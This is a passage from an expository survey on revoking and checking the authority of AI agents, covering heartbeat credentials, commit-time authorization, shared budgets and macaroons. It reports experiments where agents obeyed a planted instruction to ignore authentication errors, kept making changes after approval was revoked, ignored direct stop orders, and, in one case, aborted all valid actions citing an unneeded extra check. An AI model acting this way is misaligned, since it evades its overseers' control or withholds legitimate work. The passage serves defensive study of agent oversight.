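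If somebody wants to change the file and the workstation does not respond, the server waits for the lease to run out. This happens within ten seconds, and the workstation then stops relying on its copy, whether or not any message has reached it.

For files that many workstations share, Gray and Cheriton have the server broadcast lease renewals at regular intervals. To change such a file, the server leaves the file's lease out of the next broadcast and waits for the old lease to expire. It does not need to contact the workstations or keep a record of which ones hold copies.

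Frequent renewal is cheaper than it sounds. If a machine reads a file R times a second and each lease lasts t seconds, one request to the server covers about 1 + Rt reads. The share of reads that still require a request is therefore:

1 / (1 + Rt)

Gray and Cheriton measured 0.864 reads a second on their own system. At that rate, ten-second leases cut requests to 1 / 9.64 of their original number, a reduction of about 90%. Longer leases saved little more.

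Short-lived tokens also expire unless the issuer renews them. The issuer can therefore end one by declining to renew it, without having to notify any seller, and an attacker can't keep it valid by blocking messages.

The drawback is that an outage has the same effect as a refusal. Say a token lasts L minutes and the agent renews it every v minutes. In the worst case the issuer decides to revoke just after a renewal, and an outage begins just before one is due:

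longest exposure window = L

longest outage that every agent survives = L − v

Short-lived credentials fail closed after a delay, because an agent that cannot reach the issuer can use its current token only until it expires. With five-minute tokens renewed every minute, an outage of more than four minutes would start to block legitimate agents. Shorter tokens reduce the time a revoked agent can keep acting, but also the length of outage that legitimate agents can withstand. Sellers cannot tell whether an issuer has refused to renew a token or has crashed, so they have to allow the same time in both cases.

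### Heartbeats from a parent agent

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) moves the renewals from the issuer to the agent's parent, the agent that created it. In its motivating example, a coding assistant starts 50 sub-agents and then begins to produce insecure code. The operator shuts the assistant down, but the sub-agents keep changing the software because their one-hour tokens are still valid.

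To apply the design to the purchasing example, suppose the company runs a coordinating agent (the parent) that creates the purchasing agent (the child). The child's credential can last a long time, perhaps 24 hours, but it works only with a recent signed message from the parent, called a heartbeat. Each seller stores the parent's public heartbeat key in advance.

1. The parent divides time into periods of Δ_h seconds and numbers them. In each period it hashes its public key together with the period's number, and signs the result. That signature and the number form the heartbeat, which it sends to the child.
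2. When the child makes a request, the seller replies with a random number. The child signs the random number and the heartbeat together, using its own private key, and returns them with its credential.
3. The seller works out the current period from its own clock. If the heartbeat is more than W_max / Δ_h periods old, the seller refuses the request.
4. The seller checks both signatures, and confirms from a hash in the credential that this child belongs to this parent.

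The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old proof, and a stolen heartbeat is useless without the child's key. The seller never contacts the issuer or the parent.

Deochake recommends a heartbeat every 10 seconds and a maximum age, W_max, of 30 seconds, so the seller accepts heartbeats up to three periods old. Suppose the parent signs one at 9:00:00 and the company shuts the parent down an instant later. The heartbeat belongs to the period that ends at 9:00:10, and the seller accepts it during the next three periods as well, until 9:00:40. If the seller's clock is slow by ε seconds, it stops accepting the heartbeat ε seconds later than that. The exposure window, W_z, therefore has a limit:

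W_z ≤ W_max + Δ_h + ε

With accurate clocks this comes to 40 seconds, in which the purchasing agent can make at most 80 calls.

The checks add little time. In the faster of Deochake's two implementations, the seller's part took 0.156 milliseconds. Agents running GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, completed five software tasks in 19,700 milliseconds with heartbeats and 19,561 without, a difference of 0.71%. A heartbeat is about 168 bytes, and a thousand children need roughly 17 kilobytes a second in total.

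Deochake tested the cut-off by killing the top agent in a four-level hierarchy of 49. The other 48 all lost access within 16 seconds. That test used settings with a 20-second limit rather than the recommended 40. A separate test of the protocol at the recommended settings measured 39.2 seconds.

In another experiment, five agents using heartbeats made 48 calls in the 11.9 seconds after Deochake killed their parent, and none after that. With ordinary one-hour tokens, they made 175 calls in 44.7 seconds and could have continued for almost an hour. Deochake's chart compares 175 calls with zero because, for heartbeats, it counts only calls made after the window had closed, but comparing 175 with 48 is fairer. Deochake also planted an instruction telling an agent to ignore authentication errors. The agent obeyed and kept trying, but all ten attempts failed because the agent did not decide whether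 its calls were accepted.

### False refusals

A network that loses heartbeats could make sellers refuse legitimate agents. Deochake simulated 100 children over 100 periods at the recommended settings.

| Heartbeats lost | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 0.07% |
| 10% | 0.15% |
| 20% | 0.39% |
| 30% | 1.24% |

Deochake says the rates are low because a child has to miss four heartbeats in a row before a seller refuses it. At 10% loss the chance of that is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, which explains only a small part of the 0.15%. At 1% loss no child missed even two in a row, yet there were still some refusals. Some children probably missed their first heartbeat and had no earlier one to use. Adding those cases to the runs of four closely matches the figures at 20% and 30% loss. If so, most false refusals on a good network would occur when an agent starts up, and an operator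 could avoid them by making sure the first heartbeat arrives before the agent begins work.

The simulation treats each lost heartbeat as independent, but a real outage blocks many at once. Deochake concedes that a legitimate group of agents would freeze after 40 seconds without receiving a heartbeat, and that this is unacceptable for critical work. Deochake proposes sending heartbeats by two routes, letting sellers accept older ones, or having the parent sign some in advance, and says all three preserve safety. That seems true only of using two routes. With advance signing, for example, a child that already holds heartbeats for the next three periods can keep working for 70 seconds after its parent stops, enough for 140 calls.

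### What the 90-fold improvement compares

Deochake reports that heartbeats shorten the exposure window 90-fold compared with OAuth. The figure is 3,600 seconds divided by 40, so the comparison is with a one-hour token that sellers never check again. Heartbeats shorten the window 7.5-fold compared with a five-minute credential, and are no improvement over a live query at every call as long as the issuer can be reached.

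A service that cannot reach the issuer can fail open or fail closed. Deochake argues that OAuth queries fail open in this case, but Singla's tiered scheme, for instance, fails closed for sensitive actions. The table shows what each policy means for the purchasing agent if the issuer revokes a one-hour token just after granting it.

| How sellers check | Calls after revocation, issuer reachable | Calls after revocation, issuer down for an hour | Legitimate agents during that hour |
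|---|---|---|---|
| Live query, fail open | About 1 | 7,200 | Keep working |
| Live query, fail closed | About 1 | 0 | Stop at once |
| Five-minute token instead | 600 | 600 | Stop within five minutes |
| Heartbeats | 80 | 80 | Keep working while their parents run |

With heartbeats, the company revokes a credential by stopping the parent. Heartbeats do best in the third and fourth columns taken together. Their advantage over a live query that fails closed is that agents can keep working during an outage at the issuer, but agents can also make up to 80 calls after a revocation instead of one. Heartbeats also add a dependency on the parent. If it crashes or loses its connection to its children, the children stop within 40 seconds.

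### Clocks, keys and a parent that keeps signing

Leases and heartbeats both rely on elapsed time instead of a message, so they depend on clocks. The dangerous error is a slow clock at the party relying on the lease or heartbeat. Gray and Cheriton note that a workstation with a slow clock may keep using an expired lease, while a fast clock only causes extra traffic. For heartbeats, a seller whose clock is 30 seconds slow would have a window of 70 seconds, which Deochake confirmed by measurement. A fast clock shortens the window but can make the seller refuse legitimate agents.

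Ordinary time synchronisation keeps clocks within a tenth of a second, so clock error matters mainly for the machines that are badly configured or cut off from the network. Chrome (2025) now checks certificates against a time source that it manages itself and uses the computer's clock only as a fallback. Errors about certificate dates fell by about 8% after the change, which Chrome's developers consider especially important as certificate lifetimes get shorter.

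The parent's heartbeat key also needs protection. A thief who copies it can sign heartbeats indefinitely, so the company must then tell every seller to stop trusting the key, the kind of message the design was meant to make unnecessary. Deochake therefore assumes that the key sits in secure hardware that never releases it.

That may not be enough if an attacker controls the parent's software. A heartbeat is a signature over a period's number, and the parent can sign for future periods in advance. An attacker could have the hardware sign heartbeats for the whole next month and give them to the children, which could then keep running for that month even if the parent were shut down. Deochake advises operators to limit advance signing to a small multiple of W_max, but the hardware would have to enforce that limit itself, using a clock that the attacker cannot change.

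A parent can also misbehave while its heartbeats continue. A heartbeat shows only that the parent is running and still has its key, not whether its instructions to its children make sense. Deochake states that the design does not detect misbehaviour, and that the full exposure is the time until somebody notices plus the 40 seconds. If the coordinator starts ordering the wrong goods and the company takes 20 minutes to notice, the purchasing agent makes 2,400 calls before the shutdown and at most 80 after it.

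This also affects who can revoke. An operator that runs the parent can keep it signing heartbeats even if an outside issuer objects to its conduct. To cut the agent off by stopping the heartbeats, the issuer would have to sign them itself. Sellers could still check them without contacting anyone, but the agent would again need to reach the issuer every few seconds.

### Weighing a wrong acceptance against a wrong refusal

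How a service should respond to a failed check depends on the harm that each mistake would do. Let q be the probability that the credential has been revoked, given that the check failed. Let A be the harm of accepting a revoked credential and B the harm of refusing a good one. As with suspending a suspected agent, the service should refuse if

q > B / (A + B)

Suppose an unwanted order for 500 chairs would cost $20,000 to fix, and delaying a genuine order would cost $100. The threshold is 100 / 20,100, or about 0.5%. If one credential in a thousand has been revoked, q is 0.1%, which is below the threshold, so the seller should apparently accept the order.

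But that value of q assumes that the outage is unrelated to the request. Somebody holding a revoked token has a reason to cause an outage, or to wait for one and then send as many orders as possible. Far more than 0.5% of the orders that arrive during an outage could then use revoked credentials. A seller should therefore fail open only where A is small, or where it is confident that nobody who would benefit from a failed check could cause or exploit one.

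Looking up a price meets the first condition, as did Google's quota checks. In other cases, a refusal can do serious harm, as with the healthcare payments in the DigiCert case. For services like that, it seems better to arrange a fallback before an outage, such as a second route to the issuer or a person who can approve urgent requests.

Between these extremes, a service can limit the damage from a wrong acceptance. It might rely on its last saved list for a few minutes, or accept only small orders until the issuer responds. Singla forbids services to choose a looser tier for the sake of availability alone. This is sensible because the temptation to do so will be strongest just after an outage. The seller of the chairs could also take the order but wait to ship until the status check succeeds, which would delay a genuine customer by a few hours and prevent a thief from getting the chairs.

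## Checking authority at the moment an action takes effect

During an outage, a seller can accept an order but wait to ship it until a status check succeeds. This puts the check just before the step the seller cannot reverse. Checking at that point also makes sense when the issuer is reachable, because a status answer can be out of date seconds after it arrives.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deploys software. The agent reads an approval to put a particular version into production and prepares the deployment. The owner then withdraws the approval. When the agent submits the deployment, the service confirms that the program, its destination and its specification haven't changed, and the deployment succeeds even though the approval has been withdrawn.

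An approval like this is a credential for a single action. The agent's general credential can stay valid after the approval is withdrawn, so a live check of that credential would not reveal the withdrawal. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which withdrawing an approval can raise a version number without changing the agent's wider authority. The gateway must then refuse any permission that carries the old number.

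Security researchers call this kind of error "time of check to time of use". In the classic case, a privileged program checks that a user may open a certain file, then opens it by name. Between those steps, an attacker swaps the file for a link to one that the user may not open, and the program follows the link.

### Why earlier checks miss the change

A check at login misses whatever happens during the session. A check during planning comes later, but agents plan slowly, so things can still change before they act. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 office, banking and travel tasks and judged that 56 were exposed to this problem, because one tool call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call depended on it not having changed. In their timing tests, the gap between two such calls averaged 1.70 seconds. Merging the calls into a single tool cut it to 0.07 seconds.

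The gap is longer for agents that use web browsers. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them on nine constructed pages and five real websites. In one test, the user had said to buy a ticket only at $600 or less, and the page raised the price from $500 to $700 while the agent was planning. All ten agents bought the ticket. A warning in the prompt about changing pages made no measurable difference. Checking the page for changes just before each action stopped every attack in the test and reduced the gap from about 10 seconds of planning to 0.13 seconds.

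Even a check at the start of a tool call can come too early, because the call may pause for human approval or wait in a queue. Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, took 10,302 actions that agents proposed in a security benchmark. After all of them passed an initial check, a program changed the circumstances of most, for instance by revoking the authority or altering the target, which made 4,403 actions invalid.

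| What the service checks | Invalid actions applied, of 4,403 |
|---|---|
| Everything, but only at the start | 4,403 |
| At the end, that the action is the same | 2,665 |
| At the end, that the authority and other conditions still hold | 1,719 |
| At the end, both | 0 |

All four methods allowed all 5,899 actions that were still valid. The method in the top row is bound to fail because it never rechecks the action. The middle rows show that a late check must also cover the right things.

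### Five kinds of evidence

The commit point is the last moment when a service can stop an action from taking effect. In a deployment, it comes just before the new version goes live, and in a file read, just before the service sends the contents.

Santos-Grueiro proposes "commit-time authorization", under which a service applies an action only if it has a complete justification at the commit point. Suppose an agent wants to change the status of ticket 42 in a company's support system. Its justification can contain five kinds of evidence:

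| Evidence | What it establishes | In the ticket example |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Somebody entitled to approve this exact action has done so, and the approval is still in force | Approval 3 permits the change |
| Premises | The facts on which the approval relied still hold | The ticket is still at version 7 |
| Dependencies | Any step that had to come first is complete | The approval process has finished |
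| Binding | The request matches the approved action | Same ticket, same operation, same content |
| Eligibility | Nobody has cancelled or replaced this line of work | No separate condition here |

Every policy must require a grant and a binding. The service's policy determines whether an action also needs the other three.

Let x stand for the current state of the services together with the exact action requested. Let J be a justification made up of a grant g, premises P, dependencies O, a binding b and eligibility e. With "∧" meaning "and", the condition is:

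Valid(x, J) = Complete(J) ∧ Trusted(J) ∧ Coherent(J) ∧ Live(g) ∧ Current(P) ∧ Ready(O) ∧ Bound(b) ∧ Eligible(e)

The last five terms correspond to the rows of the table. "Complete" means that J contains each required kind of evidence exactly once. "Trusted" means that each piece comes from an issuer entitled to supply it. "Coherent" means that every piece names J as the justification it belongs to.

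An agent may have several justifications for the same action. If C is the set of them, the service may apply the action when at least one is valid:

Authorised(x, C) = ∃ J ∈ C such that Valid(x, J)

If two managers have each approved the change and one of them withdraws, the other's approval is therefore enough.

### Why the evidence must belong to one approval

Without the coherence test, a service can accept an action that no current approval covers. For example, a manager gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. Somebody then edits the ticket, which becomes version 8. The manager gives approval 4 for version 8, then revokes it, but never revokes approval 3.

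| | Is the approval in force? | Is its ticket version current? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3, for version 7 | Yes | No |
| Approval 4, for version 8 | No | Yes |

Neither approval permits a change now. But a service that looks for each kind of evidence separately will find a live approval (number 3) and a correct statement of the current version (from number 4). Both are genuine and up to date, and nobody has forged anything. The service has checked that for each kind of evidence some justification supplies it, when it should have checked that some single justification supplies every kind:

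∀ kind ∃ J (wrong)

∃ J ∀ kind (right)

The mistake is easy to make because the evidence often comes from different sources. An approval service records approvals, a ticket service records versions, and each can report its own records correctly. In Santos-Grueiro's design, each service signs its statement together with the identifier of the justification the statement was made for. The version-8 statement then names approval 4's justification, so it cannot support approval 3. If the approval service has the ticket's version, it can write the version into the approval instead.

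Santos-Grueiro gives a computer-checked proof that this works if issuers are honest, no two justifications share an identifier, and the policy requires a premise. Under these conditions, every accepted justification contains a live approval that somebody gave for the current version. This mistake has appeared only in constructed cases, so its frequency in real services is unknown.

### Combining the check and the action

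A complete justification can still go out of date between the check and the action. To close the gap, the service has to make the two "atomic", meaning that nothing can happen between them. If one database holds both the approvals and the tickets, it can do this with a lock:

1. The service locks the records that the decision depends on.
2. It checks the justification against those records.
3. If the justification is valid, it changes the ticket. If not, it refuses.
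4. It releases the lock.

A manager who tries to revoke the approval during these steps has to wait for the lock. The revocation therefore takes effect either before the check, and blocks the change, or after the change, too late to stop it. No service accepts the approval after the revocation takes effect, so the exposure window is zero.

Santos-Grueiro built a program called CommitGate that makes a preliminary check and selects a justification before the service makes the final check. A test on three services used 12 authorised and 12 unauthorised actions for each method of checking. With no checks, the services applied all 24. Rechecking the ticket or other resource just before the write stopped only three of the unauthorised actions. An atomic check of the full justification stopped all 12 and allowed all 12 authorised ones. The result was the same with or without CommitGate, so the protection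 came from the final check. CommitGate could refuse some requests earlier and report which evidence was missing.

### Reservations when approvals and data have different owners

A lock on the ticket database cannot stop somebody from revoking an approval in another company's system. For such cases Santos-Grueiro uses a reservation, which works as follows:

1. The approval service checks the justification and issues a signed reservation. The reservation names the exact action and the ticket's version, and carries an expiry time and a number for one use only.
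2. The ticket service confirms that the reservation is genuine and unexpired, that it matches the request and the ticket's current version, and that nobody has used its number before.
3. In a single step, the ticket service records the number as used and changes the ticket.

The reservation can outlive the approval. In one test, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 of a simulated clock, with expiry at tick 12. The owner revoked the approval at tick 11, but the reservation still worked at tick 12. The service refused it at tick 13. If the reservation lasts τ seconds and each clock is within ε seconds of the true time, the delay is limited:

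time from issue to use ≤ τ + 2ε

An access token has the same weakness as a reservation, but a reservation allows only one action, which somebody had approved in detail. A revoked one-hour token could let the purchasing agent make 7,200 calls.

In another experiment, five models prepared changes to a ticket whose approval was in a separate service. Santos-Grueiro revoked the approval either before the check or just after it, while the ticket itself stayed the same. All 15 attempts in each cell of this table had the same result:

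| Method | Revoked before the check | Revoked just after the check |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Applied | Applied |
| Ticket version only | Applied | Applied |
| Agent's software asks both services again | Refused | Applied |
| Reservation | Refused | Refused |

In the bottom right cell, the revocation came before the approval service had issued a reservation, so the service did not issue one. Only the test with the simulated clock covers a revocation that comes after the service has issued a reservation.

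A short reservation limits the harm but may expire before the agent can use it. When 16 workers shared one program on a desktop computer, the typical delay between receiving a reservation and using it was 342 milliseconds, and almost no 100-millisecond reservations succeeded. When each worker had its own program, the delay fell to about 21 milliseconds and more than 95% of them succeeded. All one-second reservations succeeded.

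A longer lifetime does not help when workers compete to change the same record. Only one in each group of 16 succeeded, because the first change gave the record a new version and made the other 15 reservations useless. The refusals were correct, but the refused agents have to get new approvals and start again.

### Approvals in real products

To find out whether such failures happen outside experiments, Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about flaws that vendors had since fixed. The advisories cover two coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code, and OpenClaw, an agent that runs commands on its user's machines.

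In five cases, an approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it. OpenClaw, for example, could run an approved script after somebody had rewritten it. In the other 12, nothing changed after the approval, but the product did something the approval had never covered. Cursor omitted some of a command's arguments from the text it showed the user. Claude Code could install the latest code from a branch with the same name as the approved version of a plugin.

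Revocation would not have helped in those 12 cases, since the user had no reason to withdraw the approval. Those cases need the binding test, which compares the request with what the user approved. The sample cannot show how common either failure is, because 13 of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw and Santos-Grueiro excluded some kinds of flaw, such as forged approvals.

Ordinary performance tests would miss these failures. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable approval to three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark for agents, and revoked it just before the agent changed a customer's record. Four of the five models still made the change in all three tasks, and the official scorer gave them full marks because it checks only the final database.

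### Whether agents stop when they learn of a change

If agents reliably stopped when they lost permission, checking authority at the moment an action takes effect would matter less. Santos-Grueiro tested whether they stop, using five models on 18 tasks. The instructions allowed the agent to make a change only while its approval, and the conditions under which it was given, still held. Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or altered one of those conditions after the agent had begun preparing or writing the change.

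One group of agents received no signal, a second received a factual notice with the result of their preparation, and a third had a tool for looking up the current status. The services made no checks of their own. The table counts the runs in which the agent finished the task with an unauthorised change.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
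| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because Anthropic's safety filter refused many of the requests.

Without a signal, agents could not detect many of the changes, so some of these failures were unavoidable. But in 14 of the 36 cases, an ordinary read would have revealed the change. GPT still completed eight of those 14 without authority, and Gemma completed 13.

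A notice worked well for the three strongest models but less well for Qwen, largely because in 12 of its 15 failures Qwen had sent the change together with the preparation, before any notice could arrive. The status tool made a large difference only for GPT, which looked up the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs. Sonnet did so in 12 runs and improved modestly, while Qwen never did so and did not improve. Operators therefore cannot assume that an agent with a status tool will check it at the right time.

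Older models did worse with a direct order to stop. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, sent agents such an order partway through a routine server check. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini kept working in all 40 runs, including 20 in which they acknowledged the order. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs. In a separate test of six models, agents stopped in 23% of runs when they had the choice, while software that ended the agent's loop stopped all 120 runs. The newer models may have responded better to notices partly because of the explicit rule in Santos-Grueiro's instructions.

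Leaving the final decision to a model can also block legitimate work. In another experiment, each model received the result of a validity check and had to commit the action or abort. GPT committed only 4 of 215 invalid actions, but it also aborted all 54 valid ones, with the stated reason that another check was needed. Qwen committed all 54 valid actions and 207 of the invalid ones.

### What agents do after a refusal

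The most realistic test used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Each model had to fix an old bug in a Python library, test the fix and publish it to production. Under the release instructions, the fallback if the agent lost approval for production was a separately approved staging area, where software is tried out before release.

In the runs with a silent revocation, GPT, Fable and Sonnet tried 12 times to publish to production through a service that checked only the code and its destination, and all 12 attempts succeeded. The code passed its tests each time, so the result would not have looked wrong. When the service also checked the approval in the same step as publication, it refused every attempt whose approval had been revoked and allowed all 12 attempts in the runs without a revocation.

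After those refusals, the agents published to staging in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other. None had looked up the status before trying production, although the instructions included a command for doing so. A refusal at the commit point can therefore redirect a capable agent without ending its task, at least when its instructions name an authorised alternative. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, even without a revocation, so their runs provide little evidence about the effect of refusals.

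LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, has an approval feature that pauses the agent, waits for a person to approve the proposed action, and then carries it out without rechecking the records. Even a well-behaved model cannot react to changes between the approval and the action, because it has no turn in between. In 23 runs in which the approval or the ticket changed during the pause, LangChain applied all 28 pending changes without authority. With Santos-Grueiro's check in place, the matching runs applied none.

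An agent can also invalidate its own approval. All five models sent two changes to the same ticket in one message, both approved when the ticket was at version 7. The first change created version 8, so the approval for the second was no longer valid. LangChain applied the second change anyway in all five cases, while the added check refused it each time. A person who approved both changes together may have wanted both, and if so, the check is only enforcing a badly chosen policy.

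In all these experiments, the check and the scoring used the same rule, so the perfect scores show that the software enforced its policy but not whether the policy was right.

### The cost in time

Compared with a simpler program that checked the same evidence, CommitGate added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the preliminary check. It added less than 1 millisecond on average to the full process of checking an approval, issuing a reservation and using it. That process took 47 to 57 milliseconds. The added time is therefore the overhead of CommitGate's structure, while the 47 to 57 milliseconds are closer to the time needed to use reservations at all.

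Exchanging messages and saving records takes up most of that time. In Shu's system, the check alone typically took 0.087 milliseconds, but a version that saved a permanent record of each used permission took 21.1 milliseconds. Either delay is negligible for an agent that spends several seconds planning each step.

### Limits that several agents share

Two versions of a forked agent can together spend more than the original's budget. Separate agents can also overspend together, even when every credential is valid. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives an example in which a task allows buying one item, but the agent in charge permits each of two buyers to buy one, so the company can end up with two.

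The general problem is simple arithmetic. Let s be the amount already spent, B the budget, and a₁ and a₂ two purchases that agents request at the same time. Each request can pass its own check while the two together exceed the budget:

s + a₁ ≤ B and s + a₂ ≤ B, but s + a₁ + a₂ > B

*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a team that has spent 9 of its 10 credits. Two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit, and both see a balance that permits it. If both transfers go through, the team will have spent 11 credits. The transfers come from different accounts, so an ordinary database would not detect a conflict between them.

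The check must therefore also reserve the amount, in one indivisible step. The first agent's request then takes the last credit, leaving none for the second agent's request. Peng and Wu tested this with 256 transfers against a budget that had room for 50. When the system checked the budget and then made the transfer as a separate step, about 80 went through. When it combined the steps, exactly 50 did.

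Peng and Wu also simulated a purchasing department with limits on daily costs, team budgets and stock. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit completed an average of 71.6 purchases, 59.0 of them valid. It stayed within its own cost limit because it checked and charged that limit in one step, but it relied on earlier checks of budgets and stock. Peng and Wu's system completed an average of 70.6 purchases, all valid. The simulation followed a script and used no language models.

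A large group of agents can do more damage than a small one, especially if they all react to the same news. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) gives an example in which fifty purchasing agents are each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000, while the company tolerates $250,000 of exposure in a day. A supplier's price alert prompts them all to buy at once. Checking each order separately lets the agents overdraw the shared limit by a factor of 2.4, while a shared ledger keeps them within it.

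A company can also divide the budget among its agents in advance instead of using a ledger. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves that agents checking only their own spending cannot protect a shared budget, and that fixed quotas can protect it if they add up to no more than the total. However, one agent cannot use what another has left over. Quotas are more useful when agents buy from different sellers, because no seller can see what the others have sold. With a ledger, the company would have to keep the ledger itself, for example in a gateway that all its agents' orders pass through.

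Reservations also help while a request waits for a person's approval. In Peng and Wu's tests, other agents used up the budget while a transfer was waiting. A system that checked the budget again after approval had to refuse every approved transfer. One that had reserved the money at the start could carry them all out, though the money could not be used for anything else in the meantime.

The hardest case is an order whose outcome is unknown, such as when the seller's system times out. Releasing the reserved amount could let another agent buy the item a second time, so *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) keeps that amount charged until the outcome is clear. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) allows one new attempt, and only after the service has certified that the original had no effect. In a test, its prototype blocked all 44 attacks and allowed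 all 44 matching legitimate requests.

A retry should carry the same identifier as the original request, so the seller can recognise a duplicate. This is less reliable with AI agents than with ordinary software, because after a timeout an agent may change its plan, split the order or try another tool. The new request may then not look like a repeat.

### What a check at the commit point misses

The check covers only the facts included in its policy. Shu's system stopped every kind of invalid action it was designed to detect, but in Shu's test on a broader set of 2,560 attacks, it applied an invalid action in 25% of them. Many of those attacks depended on facts outside its policy, such as where a piece of data had come from. Another system, CONTINUITY, whose developers had written the attacks, stopped all 2,560. But in Santos-Grueiro's tests, CONTINUITY allowed a change to version 8 of a ticket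 when the approval was for version 7, a condition its policy did not cover.

Tying an approval to more facts can make the check refuse valid actions. When Santos-Grueiro tied approvals to a counter that rose with every change anywhere in a service, the check refused all nine harmless actions in the test. Tying approvals only to the facts relevant to each action let all nine through. An earlier version of Shu's system refused valid actions because the approval software had replaced a record with an equivalent one under a new identifier.

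The check also relies on its issuers. A dishonest approval service can sign an approval that nobody gave, and a careless one can reuse an identifier, which would let evidence from two approvals combine again. The check does not protect against changes that bypass it. Peng and Wu mention direct database edits and administrators' scripts, which could spend a budget without the ledger recording it.

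Many services cannot check and act in one step. A company that orders through a seller's website cannot lock the seller's database, and the standard web request for conditional changes tests only whether the resource has changed, not whether the approval still stands. Peng and Wu suggest reserving the budget, recording the intended order, and sending it with an identifier the company can later use to find out what happened, but they have not built this. For websites, Jiang and colleagues propose letting browsers accept an action with a condition attached, such as "click only if this button is unchanged". Until browsers offer this, an agent that shops through web pages will always act slightly after its last check.

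## Revoking authority that one agent has passed to another

A service that checks an agent's authority at the commit point has to know where that authority comes from. If another agent passed it on, it depends on grants that the service may never have seen. Suppose a company's facilities agent (A) and its IT agent (B) each authorise the purchasing agent (C) to order supplies, and C authorises a payment agent (D) to pay the invoices. If the company then withdraws A's grant to C, whether C and D should stop depends on B's grant. The way the agents passed on their authority also determines whether anyone can stop one of them without the other.

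### Copied, exchanged and narrowed tokens

The simplest method is for C to give D a copy of its own token. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, in the draft *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, compare this to telling a friend your secret code for a night club. You can't shut the friend out without changing your own code, and the club can't tell which of you came in. They call this impersonation, and use "delegation" only for a permission that the giver can revoke separately and whose use others can trace to the recipient. Ena Infrastructure's *Ena OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange Profile for Chaining Identity and Authorization* forbids services from forwarding the same token along a chain of calls, because this breaks traceability.

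C can instead present its token to the issuer and ask for a new one for D. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues (2020) standardised such requests in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. The issuer creates D's token, so it can record that the token came from C's and can revoke it without revoking C's. However, C cannot delegate while the issuer is unreachable.

*Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)* (Yakung, 2026), an Internet-Draft that expired in September 2026, describes how an issuer can revoke a token and every token derived from it. Each token lists the identifiers of all the tokens above it, back to the first. When the issuer revokes a token, it searches for that token's identifier and also revokes every token that lists it. A child token cannot have wider permissions or a later expiry time than its parent.

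Revoking a parent doesn't change the expiry time of D's token, which can be up to 24 hours away, and the token passes local checks until then. Yakung is therefore wrong to argue that, because of the limit on expiry times, revoking a parent effectively expires its descendants even if nobody looks up their status. The draft also requires the issuer to check the parent's signature and expiry date before creating a child token, but not whether it has revoked the parent. Services look up only the token presented to them, so a child that the issuer created after the revocation would pass.

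Some issuers choose not to revoke tokens already derived from a revoked key. According to Ory's *Token derivation security*, revoking a parent key blocks new child tokens, but existing ones work until they expire. Ory's documentation describes this as intentional, since one revocation could otherwise end thousands of active sessions.

### Credentials that the holder can narrow

A macaroon is a token that its holder can restrict without contacting anyone. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced it in *Macaroons* (2014). It relies on HMAC, a keyed hash that combines a secret key with a text. Nobody can practically work back from the result to the key. The service starts with a secret key K and an identifier, and each holder can add conditions, called caveats:

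s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "invoices under $500 only")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "today only")

A macaroon contains the identifier, the caveats and only the last of these values. If C holds s₀, it can add the $500 caveat, compute s₁ and give D the new macaroon. D can add another caveat, but it can't remove the $500 limit without s₀. The service holds K, so it can recompute the chain and check that the request satisfies every caveat.

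This makes delegation easy, but the service has no list of what it may need to revoke. Storj, a cloud storage company, uses macaroons, and its *Access Revocation* page says its servers cannot determine whether holders have created further grants.

In Storj's design document *Access revocation*, the server revokes D's macaroon by adding its value, s₁, to a list. For each request, the server recomputes every value in the macaroon's chain and refuses the request if any of them is on the list. D loses access, as does anyone D passed the macaroon to, but C can keep using its own macaroon, whose value is s₀. C can request the revocation itself by showing that its own value appears earlier in D's chain. In a test with a million revoked values, checking a macaroon with 500 caveats took less than 6 milliseconds. The server also saves recent results, so a recently used macaroon may keep working after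 it is revoked, until the saved result expires.

Fly.io, a cloud hosting company, revokes more coarsely. According to its *Operationalizing Macaroons*, it blocks the random identifier at the start of the macaroon, which revokes every macaroon derived from the same original. Revoking D's access this way would also revoke C's. That is reasonable for a user logging out, one of Fly.io's main uses, but not for removing one helper. Fly.io answers more than 98% of its checks from saved results, so its software regularly fetches new revocations and discards all saved results if it loses contact for too long.

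If C uses macaroons to give two agents the same authority, the agents receive identical macaroons, because the same key and caveat always produce the same value. Nobody can then revoke one without revoking the other. C can avoid this by adding a caveat that names the recipient.

Biscuits, a newer kind of token, avoid the problem. A holder can narrow a Biscuit without contacting anyone by adding a block, which carries a public-key signature. Any service with the public key can verify the token, whereas only the service that knows a standard macaroon's secret can verify that macaroon. Biscuit's reference code takes a revocation identifier from each block's signature, and even two tokens with the same contents get different identifiers. Services need a separate record of the identifiers the issuer has revoked.

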